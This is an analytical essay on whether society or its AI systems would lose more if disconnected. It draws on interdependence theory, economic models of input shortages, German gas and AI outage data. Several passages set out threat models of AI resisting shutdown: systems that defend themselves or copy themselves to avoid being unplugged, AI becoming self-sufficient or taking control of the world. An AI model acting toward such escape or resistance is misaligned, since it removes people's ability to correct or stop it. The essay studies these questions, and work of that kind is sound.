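# Measuring who loses more when society and its AI systems are disconnected

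## Sensitivity, vulnerability and the question of who could afford to disconnect

Societies and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they use depend on each other, so both would lose something if they were disconnected. Hospitals, banks and software firms hand routine work to AI services, and those services run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, network links and people to repair them. Scholars of international relations call a relationship asymmetric interdependence when both sides would lose from a break but one would lose more. Since the 1970s they have developed a vocabulary for working out which side that is. They had oil, grain and currencies in mind, but much of the vocabulary also applies to whether society or its AI systems would lose more from disconnection.

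Suppose a hospital, a bank and a software firm lose their AI services on the same day because the data centres running them have lost power. The three organisations may be in serious trouble, even though an hour later the AI side looks worse off by almost any measure. No model is running in the data centres, while doctors still see patients, the bank still holds its deposits and programmers can still use their computers. But if the hospital uses AI to sort scans by urgency, scans pile up, and if the bank uses it to screen payments, staff must either hold payments or let them through unscreened. The software firm may lose only a day's code.

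After a month, the ranking of who loses more may have changed. The hospital might have found extra staff to read scans and the bank might have returned to its old screening rules, while the software firm might have discovered that none of its staff understand the code the AI wrote. Whether the data centres have power again depends almost entirely on people having restored it. After five years, the organisations have had time to train staff and rebuild their procedures, while a data centre that stayed without power may have lost its technicians, spare parts and customers. So no one can say who is worse off without setting a date and specifying what each side is allowed to do before then.

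### Costs before and after adaptation

The standard way of fixing both comes from *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of Keohane and Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They define dependence as being determined or significantly affected by outside forces, and interdependence as mutual dependence. They call dealings without significant costly effects mere interconnectedness. A country that imports all its oil depends much more on those imports continuing than a country that spends the same sum on imported furs, jewellery and perfume, which it could do without. By the same test, a bank depends on an AI company if its payments cannot clear without the company's model, but is only connected to it if employees now and then ask a chatbot to polish an email. In the first case the model is an embedded AI service, one that an organisation's routine work relies on.

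Interdependence in this sense need not be beneficial. Keohane and Nye count the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union as a case of it. They are most interested in uneven interdependence, because the party that would lose less from a change in the relationship has a potential bargaining advantage, though it may gain much less than that advantage would suggest.

To find the party that would lose less, they separate two kinds of harm. Sensitivity is how quickly and how severely a disruption harms those affected before they change their policies or arrangements. This definition assumes that arrangements stay fixed, which is often true for a while, either because new policies take time to devise or because the parties have committed themselves to a set of rules. When oil prices rose in the early 1970s, Japan was more sensitive than the United States because it imported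 a larger share of its oil. The United States was sensitive too, as the queues at its petrol stations showed.

Vulnerability is the loss, in money and time, that remains after those affected have adapted as well as they can. Keohane and Nye illustrate how it differs from sensitivity with two countries that each import 35 percent of the petroleum they need. A price rise affects both in the same way at first, so they look equally sensitive. But one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, while the other has no alternative and is therefore more vulnerable.

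Two graphs in the same chapter plot cost against time for three countries, A, B and C, after a single outside shock such as a rise in the price of oil. In the first, no government changes its policy. A's cost starts somewhat above B's and far above C's, and C's gradually falls because the higher price leads people there to burn less oil. The area under each line is that country's total sensitivity over the period, though strictly one should discount later costs. In the second graph, the governments respond. A changes its policy at the start of the second period and by the third has cut its cost almost to nothing, perhaps because it had undeveloped energy sources. B and C can do much less, so their costs continue. A is therefore the least vulnerable of the three, although the shock hurt it most at first.

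Any measure of loss should also include the burden of adapting, such as rationing or building expensive domestic supply. Even when an alternative exists, people may not take it up. Keohane and Nye list political will and governmental ability alongside physical resources, and they note that a lack of domestic agreement slowed American efforts to form an energy policy after 1973. Similarly, a hospital that could hire more radiologists still has to decide to do it, find the money and wait for them to arrive.

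A high import share shows sensitivity at most, not vulnerability. Keohane and Nye use the example of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made. The United States imported about 85 percent of its supply, but they argue that this figure does not show American vulnerability to the exporters until one knows what substitutes would cost, "in time as well as money". Much of the evidence people cite about reliance on AI is like the bauxite figure. If a survey found that an AI system answered nine in ten of a bank's customer queries, it would show that the bank would struggle on the first morning without the system, but not whether it could staff a call centre within a fortnight. A low share can also mislead, because a firm could be highly vulnerable to losing a service that handles two percent of its tasks if nobody else can do those tasks and everything downstream waits for them.

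Most of these examples look at one side at a time. The chapter's most useful case for comparing both sides is the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1975. Both countries were sensitive. Soviet purchases drove American grain prices up sharply, and a shortage of American surpluses could have caused the Soviet government political as well as economic trouble. To decide which country was more vulnerable, Keohane and Nye compared their alternatives. Without Soviet buyers, the Americans could store the grain, accept lower prices at home or send more food aid abroad. Without American grain, the Soviets would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The American options were easier to bear, so the Soviet Union was more vulnerable. Comparing society with its AI systems requires the same two lists of alternatives, but they are harder to draw up because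 nobody has yet tried most of the options on either list.

### Dependence as what it costs to leave

The underlying idea is older than the terms. The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that what a country gains from trade is the same thing as the impoverishment it would suffer if the trade stopped. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, quotes the passage and argues that political scientists had spent a decade reinventing the idea. Baldwin defines dependence as a relationship that would be costly to break, where the cost is an opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up compared with the best alternative left. He finds this usage in a seventeenth-century complaint about England's reliance on foreign hemp, and in ordinary speech. A person who lives within walking distance of ten drugstores does not feel dependent on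 any one of them, but would if there were only one within fifty miles.

The drugstore test also applies to AI, where it separates two events that people easily confuse. In a single-provider withdrawal, one company's models disappear while its rivals' models stay available. In a general withdrawal, all models of a given class disappear at once, so switching providers does not help. A software firm may depend heavily on AI without depending on any particular AI company, just as the person with ten drugstores still depends on medicine.

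Hirschman's identity implies that usefulness and dependence grow together. If an AI service saves a bank ten million dollars a year compared with the best alternative, then losing it costs the bank ten million dollars a year. The two figures match only while that alternative still exists. If the bank measured the saving in the year it adopted the service, it was comparing AI with a department of trained people. If that department has since closed, the loss in the first year of a withdrawal will be larger than the annual saving ever was, and some of the difference will persist until the bank has trained new people.

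Baldwin had a complaint about Keohane and Nye's terms as well. He accepted that sensitivity and vulnerability are different things and objected to calling the former a kind of interdependence; there is a difference, he remarked, between a drunk and an alcoholic. He would have preferred "mutual sensitivity". The label matters little here, but one of his reasons does. Citing the economist Richard Cooper, he pointed out that trade can respond strongly to foreign prices precisely because buyers find it easy to switch to home-made goods, and in that case they lose little by switching. A firm that moves its work from one AI company to another at every change of price will show up in usage data as extremely responsive to each of them, and it may depend on none. (Cooper had in mind the responsiveness of transactions, whereas Keohane and Nye count costs, so the warning applies mainly to inferences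 from usage data.)

Opportunity cost does not specify when losses occur. Disconnecting may be ruinous in the first week but do little harm by the third year, or the reverse. Distinguishing losses before adaptation from losses after it is still the better way to capture this change.

### Too dependent to switch off, or too dependent to survive

Two opposed claims about AI depend on this comparison. The first, called the lock-in claim here, is that society will come to rely on AI too heavily to switch it off. The second, the upkeep claim, is that AI cannot last without infrastructure that humans run, so humans keep the advantage.

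Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, contains an early statement of the lock-in claim. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which people let machines make more and more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for any human to make, and people depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide". Kaczynski presented this as one of two possibilities; in the other, humans keep control of the machines. In Keohane and Nye's terms, "suicide" is an extreme claim about vulnerability, since it means that no adaptation would be good enough. The passage describes a mechanism, in which the people who could have done the work no longer can, but gives no evidence of how far this would go or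 how long people would take to relearn what they had handed over.

Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the British Foreign Office had asked that question. The paper coins the word "un-unpluggability" and sorts its causes into six properties. Five affect whether a switch would work: a system may gain power too rapidly for anyone to react, gain it too imperceptibly for anyone to notice, have no single point of failure, be able to defend itself, or copy itself and spread. The sixth, dependence, affects whether anyone would want to use the switch. Sourbut compares it with banks that are "too big to fail", which usually means that their failure would do too much damage to everything around them. Such damage makes unplugging a system less attractive overall, and it gives the particular people who would be harmed a reason to resist, so Sourbut asks who the "we" proposing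 to unplug it are. Sourbut expected dependence to become a problem sooner than the other five properties, and thought the pressure against unplugging might come as much from emotional attachment to AI systems as from economic need.

The fullest recent treatment is *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October 2026 (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). Sienicki and Sienicki grant that an off switch is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, but worry that an organisation can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They make the capacity to intervene a function of six factors, including how much important functions depend on the system and whether independent fallback capacity is available. They give the function no particular form and the factors no values, so it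 is only a checklist and cannot show whether any real hospital or bank has become unable to disconnect, though its emphasis is sensible. They do not regard lock-in as inevitable, because independent fallbacks, maintained human expertise and tested transition procedures all make stopping less disruptive. A fallback here is a tested way of doing a task without the AI service that normally does it. Testing matters because the hospital in the opening example may have a binder of manual procedures, but if no one on the night shift has ever used them, it is difficult to say how much they lower its vulnerability.

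The upkeep claim also began as a retort. When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI, Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and start "turning these computers off", Scientific American reported. The journalist Timothy B. Lee later made a more careful argument in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, his Understanding AI review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Lee observes that chess players start with equal pieces, so a small edge in intelligence can decide the game. He argues that governments and companies, by contrast, already hold the essential resources, so an AI system that turned against them would start at a massive material disadvantage.

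Estimates of how much human work the machines need are so far guesses. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots behind it, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if all humans died. Cotra writes that today's systems clearly lack the capabilities this would take. In a debate with Lee, she estimated that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, though Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of production and count. They disagree about how long AI will need people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), Cotra considers a self-sufficient AI population more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never comes. So even if the upkeep claim is true now, it may not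 remain true.

The argument has a further gap, because showing that AI systems would fail without tens of millions of people does not show that those people could or would stop work together. Cotra's test removes every human being at once because she wants to know when AI systems could cause human extinction without destroying themselves. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND uses it the same way in Scientific American, where he lists the ability to carry on without human support as one of four things an AI system would need to wipe out humanity. But when a society disconnects its AI systems, its electricians and chip engineers are still alive. They would have to refuse to work for those systems, or someone would have to stop them, for as long as the disconnection lasted. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control of the world while still relying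 on humans for key physical tasks.

The lock-in claim and the upkeep claim can both be true, though supporters of each often write as if establishing theirs disproved the other. Baldwin retells a story by Norman Angell, a British writer on international affairs, about two men in a leaky boat far from shore. One rows and the other bails. When the rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Society and AI may depend on each other in the same way, since society could suffer badly without AI while data centres stop running without technicians. Evidence for either dependence doesn't settle which side would fail sooner if they were disconnected, or whether either could learn to do the other's work.

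Supporters of both claims also tend to treat evidence of sensitivity as evidence of vulnerability. Chaos on the first day of an outage shows that a bank had no immediate substitute, but Kaczynski's claim of "suicide" requires that it could never find one. On the other side, a model stops as soon as its power is cut, so it is about as sensitive to a power cut as anything can be. Its vulnerability depends on how soon the power comes back, who has a reason to restore it and whether the equipment still works when they do. It might suffer the greater shock and recover almost completely, like country A in the graphs, or it might just as easily turn out like country B.

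### From countries to AI systems

Keohane and Nye thought their framework applied to dealings between governments and multinational corporations as well as between states. Their example was an oil company whose contract lets it set output and prices, but whose host government could bear the consequences of cancelling the contract. Extending the framework to AI is a bigger step, for three reasons.

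The definitions apply only to parties that can lose something they value. Keohane and Nye say the costs and benefits of a relationship depend partly on the actors' values, and Baldwin defines the benefits in terms of the parties' values. An AI system may have no interests of its own. In that case, a data centre without power is just a machine that has stopped, and anyone measuring the losses has to decide whose loss, if anyone's, to count on the AI side.

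Whether or not AI systems have interests of their own, their owners do, and those owners are part of society. Unlike Soviet grain buyers and American farmers, who lived in different countries, an AI company's shareholders and employees live in the society that would disconnect its systems. They use the same banks and hospitals as everyone else there, and the company's lost revenue is one of society's losses.

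Society and its AI systems also share supplies. A hospital and the data centre that sorts its scans may draw on the same power grid, so an operator who cuts the electricity to one may cut it to both. The United States, by contrast, could stop selling grain to the Soviet Union without reducing its own supply.

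## How to calculate what an economy loses when an input disappears

Economists typically estimate what a country loses when oil, chips or electricity run short by multiplying the input's share of spending by the percentage cut in its supply. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that, for a small shock, the result is roughly the percentage fall in output. If an economy spent 2 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of the final goods and services it produces in a year) on AI services and lost a tenth of them, its output would fall by about 0.2 percent.

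In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) write the theorem as d log Y / d log A = λ, where Y is total output, A is the productivity of the industry that suffers the shock, and λ is that industry's sales divided by GDP. A firm keeps buying an input until one more unit would add no more than it costs, so a firm that loses its last unit loses roughly what it paid for that unit. The calculation therefore requires no information about who supplies whom or how easily buyers could find a replacement. It assumes that the economy is efficient, so that prices match what an extra unit is worth, and that the cut is small enough that firms lose only their least valuable units.

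### AI's share of spending

Anthropic, which makes Claude, had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about $10 billion that quarter, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. At that pace, their combined annual revenue would be about $108 billion, or about 0.09 percent of 2025 world GDP, which was $118 trillion according to a World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. By Hulten's theorem, losing a tenth of the two companies' services would cost the world about $11 billion a year, or less than 0.01 percent of output.

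This is a rough estimate. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, and the total omits Google and every other developer. The estimate will also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Even if including the missing developers doubled the total, the share would remain below 0.2 percent.

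Sales figures also leave out much of what people use. Using a free chatbot adds nothing to sales. A bank that runs a model on its own computers pays for chips, electricity and engineers, so its spending is recorded under those items, and a shop may buy customer-service software without knowing it contains a language model. Even when customers pay, the price may be far below what the service is worth to them. This gap between price and worth matters little for a small cut, because the units lost first are worth about what they cost, but in a complete withdrawal customers lose the most valuable units too.

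### What people would accept to give it up

One way to measure consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, is to offer them money to go without it. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024 (Wall Street Journal, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google made about $7 billion in American revenue from their generative AI products that year.

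Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person received a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and said yes or no. The researchers used the answers to estimate how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. The area under the resulting demand curve, up to $500, gives the average compensation a user would need. That average was $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying the March figure by 115 million users and twelve months gives $172 billion a year.

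The median user would have accepted about $11. The average therefore combines a large group who would hardly mind with a small group who would mind very much. Twelve percent refused even $500, and because the calculation stops at that amount, the true average is probably higher. With other characteristics equal, the median value regular users placed on the tools was $36.90 higher than that of infrequent users. In a later update, *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen put the yearly total at $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

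The survey question covers the loss of all AI tools, but for only one person at a time. A respondent who gives up ChatGPT for a month can still ask a colleague to use it, and still has a bank that screens payments with AI. If everyone lost AI at once, the colleague and the bank would lose it too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also warn that a year without AI might require more than twelve times the monthly compensation, and that respondents may forget the AI built into search engines and other products. People's answers to hypothetical offers are also an imperfect guide. Consumer surplus measures what users gain, while GDP measures production, so $172 billion of surplus is not a forecast of how much GDP would fall.

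The surveys provide limited evidence about losing a single company's models. People who used several AI tools did not value access to AI significantly more than people who used one, and users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude gave similar valuations. The researchers suggest that the average user may find the tools easy to substitute. If so, most of these users would lose little from a single provider's withdrawal.

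### Why the share misleads when the cut is large

Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to Walmart and the electricity industry should do equal damage, because each has sales of roughly 4 percent of American GDP. Baqaee and Farhi find this hard to believe for large shocks. The economist Larry Summers made the same point in a 2013 speech. He said that if a country lost 80 percent of its electricity, there wouldn't be much of an economy left, but some economists would argue that the loss couldn't exceed about 3 percent because electricity was only 4 percent of the economy.

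The theorem is correct for small shocks but not for large ones, because the share changes as the input becomes scarce. When buyers have no good substitute, they bid up the price, and their spending on the input rises even though they get less of it. Each further unit lost then reduces output by more than the one before.

The oil crises of the 1970s show how much this can matter. Baqaee and Farhi measured the shock as a 13 percent fall in world oil production relative to trend. Crude oil was 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972, so the simple rule gives a loss of 0.23 percent. By 1979 the share had risen to 7.6 percent. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, they got a loss of 0.61 percent, more than two and a half times as large. They admit that the 13 percent figure is debatable, but the ratio between the two losses does not depend on it.

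Forecasters can't average AI's shares before and after a withdrawal, because the second share can be measured only once the withdrawal has happened. They have to assume a value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other inputs can replace AI. An elasticity of 2 means that when an input's price rises 1 percent relative to other inputs, buyers cut their relative use of it by about 2 percent. The higher the elasticity, the easier the input is to replace. At zero, production needs inputs in fixed proportions. For example, a car needs one steering wheel, and extra tyres can't replace it.

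### A formula for complete removal

The usual way to turn an elasticity into a loss is a production function in which the elasticity stays constant:

Y = [w·x^((s−1)/s) + (1−w)·z^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Y is output, x is the quantity of AI services and z the quantity of everything else, all measured relative to their levels before the withdrawal. The letter w stands for AI's share of spending at that time, and s for the elasticity of substitution. Now remove AI completely, so that x is zero, and let people spend the money they save on other inputs. Those inputs used to receive a fraction 1 − w of the budget and now receive all of it. If their prices do not change, z rises to 1/(1 − w). Putting both values into the function gives

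Y = (1−w)^(1/(s−1))

provided that s is greater than 1. Suppose AI's share of spending were 2 percent, more than twenty times the present figure for the two companies. The loss would then depend far more on the elasticity than on the share. The last column of the table gives the loss if the money cannot buy any more of the other inputs, perhaps because the people who could do the work are not available.

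| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Output lost if the money buys other inputs | Output lost if other inputs stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.2 | 9.6% | 11.4% |

At an elasticity of 2, the formula happens to give the same loss as Hulten's theorem extended to the complete removal of an input. The theorem overstates the loss fourfold at an elasticity of 5 and understates it almost fivefold at 1.2.

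With an elasticity of 1 or less, removing an input completely brings output to zero, however small the input's share. For AI, that can't be the permanent result, because the world economy worked without chatbots as recently as 2021. Such a low elasticity can still describe the first days or weeks, while organisations are still arranged around the missing service, and for that period a large cut is a more sensible case to study than a total one. Suppose s = 0.5, AI's share is still 2 percent, and 90 percent of AI services are removed while all other inputs stay fixed. The exponent (s−1)/s is then −1, so output is 1 / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98), or about 0.85 of its former level, a loss of about 15 percent. Hulten's theorem gives a loss of 1.8 percent. If 99 percent of the services disappeared, the loss would be about two thirds of output, so in this range output depends heavily on the last few percent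 of surviving capacity.

With today's share of 0.09 percent, the same 90 percent cut gives a loss of about 0.8 percent, which is ten times the simple rule's result but still modest. Anyone who claims that losing AI now would be ruinous therefore has to argue that its sales badly understate its role, or that substitution is harder than an elasticity of 0.5 implies. Both may be true of particular organisations. The function treats the economy as one firm, so a loss of 0.8 percent could mean that everyone is slightly worse off or that a few hospitals have stopped working.

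### The elasticity depends on how long people have had to adapt

In their model of the American economy, Baqaee and Farhi set the elasticity between the materials and services that industries buy from one another at 0.001, which means industries use them in nearly fixed proportions. They set the elasticity between those purchases and labour at 0.5. They took these values from research on how industries respond over a few years at most. They also point out that firms within an industry can replace one another much more easily than industries can. That suggests using a high elasticity when a single provider withdraws and a much lower one when all providers do.

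Elasticities also tend to rise with time. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares two earlier findings. Barrot and Sauvagnat found that over a single quarter, firms' inputs behave as complements, meaning that a shortage of one reduces the use of the others. Carvalho and colleagues found that over a year, inputs were weak substitutes. Substitution gets easier because a firm at first has only its existing contracts, staff and equipment, but months later it may have found another supplier, redesigned the product or hired people.

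Workers also take time to change industries. Baqaee and Farhi ran their model with workers tied to their industries, which they think is more realistic for the short run, and again with workers free to move. Nonlinear effects added an average yearly loss from ordinary industry shocks of about 0.23 percent of output when workers couldn't move and about 0.1 percent when they could.

These differences correspond to the distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability. An estimate of sensitivity would use a low elasticity and hold other inputs fixed, since no one has yet changed anything. An estimate of vulnerability would use a higher elasticity and let money and people move to wherever they are most useful. With the hypothetical 2 percent share, an economy might lose 15 percent of output at first, with a tenth of its AI services still running, and later settle at a loss of 2 percent with none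 at all. The recovery time is how long it takes to get from the first loss to the second. Neither calculation includes the cost of adjusting, such as training staff, which Keohane and Nye count as part of vulnerability.

The long-run elasticity is not necessarily high, though. A firm that has dismissed the people who used to do the work may be unable to find a substitute at any price for some time, so its elasticity can be lower in 2030 than it was in 2026. Importers face a milder form of this problem because they plan in advance and struggle to change their plans once a dispute has begun. For this reason, Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measure an importer's exposure to a cut-off by its import share, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace.

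### When production simply stops

Elliott and Jackson object that lowering the elasticity does not turn a long-run model into a short-run one. Even with an elasticity of zero, such models usually assume that prices adjust, workers move to where they are needed and the scarce input goes to the buyers who value it most. In an actual shortage, a car factory without chips closes for a week, leaving idle workers and half-finished cars that most economic models do not account for.

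In their own model, every producer has a recipe that lists how much labour and how much of each input it needs for one unit of output. They follow a shock over four periods. In the short run, suppliers, prices, workers and recipes all stay as they were. In the medium run, prices move and scarce goods go to their most valuable uses. In the long run, workers change jobs too, and in the very long run, firms adopt new recipes.

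The short-run calculation starts by reducing the output of the producer that suffers the shock, by 10 percent for example, so that every customer receives 10 percent less. Each customer then produces only as much as its scarcest input allows and passes the shortage on to its own customers in the same proportion. This step is repeated across the network until no producer's output falls further. The total loss is the value of the final goods that never get made.

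One of their examples shows that the elasticity is not responsible for the difference. It has a raw material, an intermediate good and a final good, all made with fixed recipes, so the elasticity is zero throughout. Sales of the raw material equal a fifth of GDP. If its producers become 10 percent less productive, the long-run loss is about 2 percent, because workers move into producing the raw material. In the short run workers can't move, and the loss is 10 percent.

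Computer chips give a more realistic example. The market for integrated circuits is worth about $500 billion, so by Hulten's theorem a 5 percent productivity loss there costs about $25 billion in the long run. But the goods that contain these circuits, or need them at some stage of production, are worth about $5 trillion. If 5 percent of the circuits fail to arrive and 5 percent of those goods go unmade, the short-run loss is $250 billion. The price of the circuits hardly matters in this calculation, which is why a missing chip that costs a few cents can delay the production of a car.

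Elliott and Jackson prove that the short-run loss cannot exceed the percentage cut in an input multiplied by the value of all final goods that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The loss reaches that limit if the shock hits every producer of the input and everyone who makes a given good uses the same set of inputs. It can be smaller if some customers also buy from suppliers that escaped the shock, or if a competitor makes the same product in another way. As evidence that shortages spread, they cite Japan's 2011 earthquake. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that it reduced the country's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, and damage within the stricken areas explains less than 0.1 points of that.

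For AI, this method measures how much of the economy cannot produce without it, rather than how much firms spend on it. Suppose goods and services worth 30 percent of GDP needed an embedded AI service at some stage of production. A general withdrawal that removed a tenth of AI capacity could then reduce GDP by up to 3 percent in the short run, even if firms spent very little on AI.

The method's weak point is its assumption of a fixed recipe, in which every input is indispensable. That is true of steering wheels in car production but not of most present uses of AI. If a steelworks uses a chatbot to draft its emails, an analyst could wrongly count its entire output as dependent on AI, though it would make just as much steel without the chatbot. The calculation should include only embedded services whose loss would stop production, and an analyst can't identify those from a list of AI customers.

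The assumption that surviving suppliers cannot deliver more also suits car parts better than software. A bank could perhaps send its queries to another AI supplier's model within a day, if that supplier had spare computing capacity. The supplier would probably have less to spare if thousands of other firms switched on the same day.

For a general withdrawal, the medium run may be the more useful part of the model. If a tenth of AI capacity survived, the loss would depend heavily on whether that capacity went to sorting a hospital's scans or to polishing emails. In the short-run model, every customer loses the same proportion of its supply. In the medium run, prices can move or someone can set priorities, so the surviving capacity can go to the hospital. Elliott and Jackson show that there is no upper limit on the ratio of the short-run loss to the medium-run loss.

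### Germany without Russian gas

Economists had an unusual chance to test the elasticity approach in Germany in 2022. Russia had supplied more than half of Germany's gas before invading Ukraine that February, and in the spring Germans argued about whether their economy could survive without that gas. In *What If?*, published in March, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast that an immediate stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. Elliott and Jackson note that they varied the elasticity of substitution to represent shorter and longer adjustment periods.

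Others expected much worse. Industrial leaders warned of lasting destruction, and the economist Tom Krebs calculated that output could fall by as much as 12 percent once lost production had also reduced demand. Much of the disagreement was about substitution. Those who expected a catastrophe assumed that production required a fixed amount of gas, and that if a chemical plant closed, all the factories that used its products would close too. The forecasters replied that some firms would change fuels, some would import the product instead of making it, and households would turn down the heating.

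Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas company, reduced deliveries through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline from June 2022 and had stopped them by early September. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann reviewed the outcome a year later in *The Power of Substitution*. Germany had cut its gas consumption by about a fifth, with industry saving more than households. Energy-intensive production fell sharply, but industrial output as a whole fell only slightly, and the country had a mild recession that winter. (Moll and Schularick were among the authors of the original forecast, so they were marking their own work.)

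The result counts heavily against the predictions of collapse. It gives weaker support to the particular elasticities in the forecast, which was for an immediate stop in spring. The actual stop came months later, after Germany had filled much of its storage, and a mild winter then reduced the need for heating. Storage was still more than half full when the winter ended, so a colder one would not necessarily have caused rationing, but it would have left less in reserve.

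Losing Russian gas cost Germany more than the dip in GDP, partly because subsidies supported output. The government set aside up to €200 billion to shield households and firms from energy prices. This money kept some businesses open and supported demand, but taxpayers bore part of the cost. Germans also had to pay foreign suppliers more for energy, which made them poorer without reducing the volume of goods they produced.

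Replacement imports are the main limit on what we can learn from this case. Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium sent more gas, and Germany built terminals for liquefied gas from overseas. Germany lost its main supplier but never came close to losing gas altogether. In the terms used here for AI, this was a single-provider withdrawal in which rival suppliers could fill much of the gap, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a general withdrawal.

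AI would be easier to replace than gas in some ways. A firm does not need a new pipeline or port to switch to another company's model, and many people still remember how they worked before they had AI. But a bank can't store AI answers in advance the way Germany stored gas, so it would have no reserve unless it kept its own model and the computers to run it. An AI outage also might not come in stages over three months, as the gas cutoff did. German officials could use meter readings to see which industries used gas and how much, and economists could use decades of price changes to estimate how users respond. For AI, they have only a few years of rapidly changing use and some outages too short to show how firms would adapt.

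## What happened when access to AI was withdrawn

Since 2023, people have lost access to AI services for anything from eighteen minutes to about four weeks. Most of these withdrawals were technical failures, but governments ordered some, and ten volunteers in South Korea gave up language models for four days for a study. Nearly all the evidence concerns sensitivity, because the services came back before users had to find a permanent replacement.

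### How often AI services fail

Ookla, which measures the performance of internet services, counted 6 major disruptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in the United States in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla used complaints from Downdetector, a website where people report faults. It counted a major disruption on any day when a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports for January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted each service separately, so the maximum for the first quarter of 2026 was 360 disruptions, or one per day for each of the four services.

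Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days in early 2026, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. These counts don't reliably show how much more often one service failed than another, because the threshold for a disruption day depends on each service's median number of reports. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, and a steady flow began only in mid-July as more people adopted it. The quiet months lowered its median, so by 2026 a fairly ordinary fault may have been enough to pass the threshold. ChatGPT had many users throughout, so only a very large failure would register; its worst day, 2 December 2025, brought about 68,000 reports. The three services other than Claude had 12 disruption days in early 2026, compared with at most six a year earlier, so there was probably a real increase, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

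User reports also show little about what people lost. A complaint from someone who missed a deadline looks the same as one from someone who couldn't get a recipe, and a day with a fault counts once whether the fault lasted twenty minutes or ten hours.

Some of the failures began outside the AI companies. Faults in Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 and Microsoft's on 29 October disrupted people's use of AI. Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that firms using AI therefore take on the cloud company's risk as well as the AI company's. A bank that buys models from two AI companies may still depend on a single cloud provider for both.

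### The morning of 3 September 2026

The closest thing so far to a general withdrawal was a morning when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, all had outages. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic's lasted from 6.23 to 9.16 am Pacific time. OpenAI's began at about 7.43 and ended at 9.15 according to ITPro, or 9.55 according to Notebookcheck. xAI reported a fix at 10.05. All three companies had problems at the same time for at least an hour and a half.

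OpenAI and Anthropic both described the problem as "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual failed, so some users may have noticed nothing. Anthropic users who did get errors could not fall back on an older Anthropic model, because the company's list of affected models ran from its newest, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, back to Opus 4.6.

The cause is only partly known. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no failures in their cloud services that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro its systems were working normally. SpaceX said an outage at its Memphis computing centre had affected Grok, and apologised to its "compute partners". Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. A fault there could explain two of the three failures, but SpaceX did not name the partners in its apology, and Anthropic also uses computers from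 several other companies.

Some users on X suggested that OpenAI's service failed because people locked out of Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since OpenAI's trouble started about 80 minutes after Anthropic's. But OpenAI told Wired that it had suffered a "routing error". Both explanations could be true, because a surge of traffic can expose a hidden fault. However, displaced users could also have gone to Gemini, and Google posted no outage notice. Downdetector still collected about 500 reports for Gemini, so either Google had a fault it did not announce or people were reporting a problem that lay elsewhere. OpenAI could show whether there was a surge by publishing its traffic for that morning.

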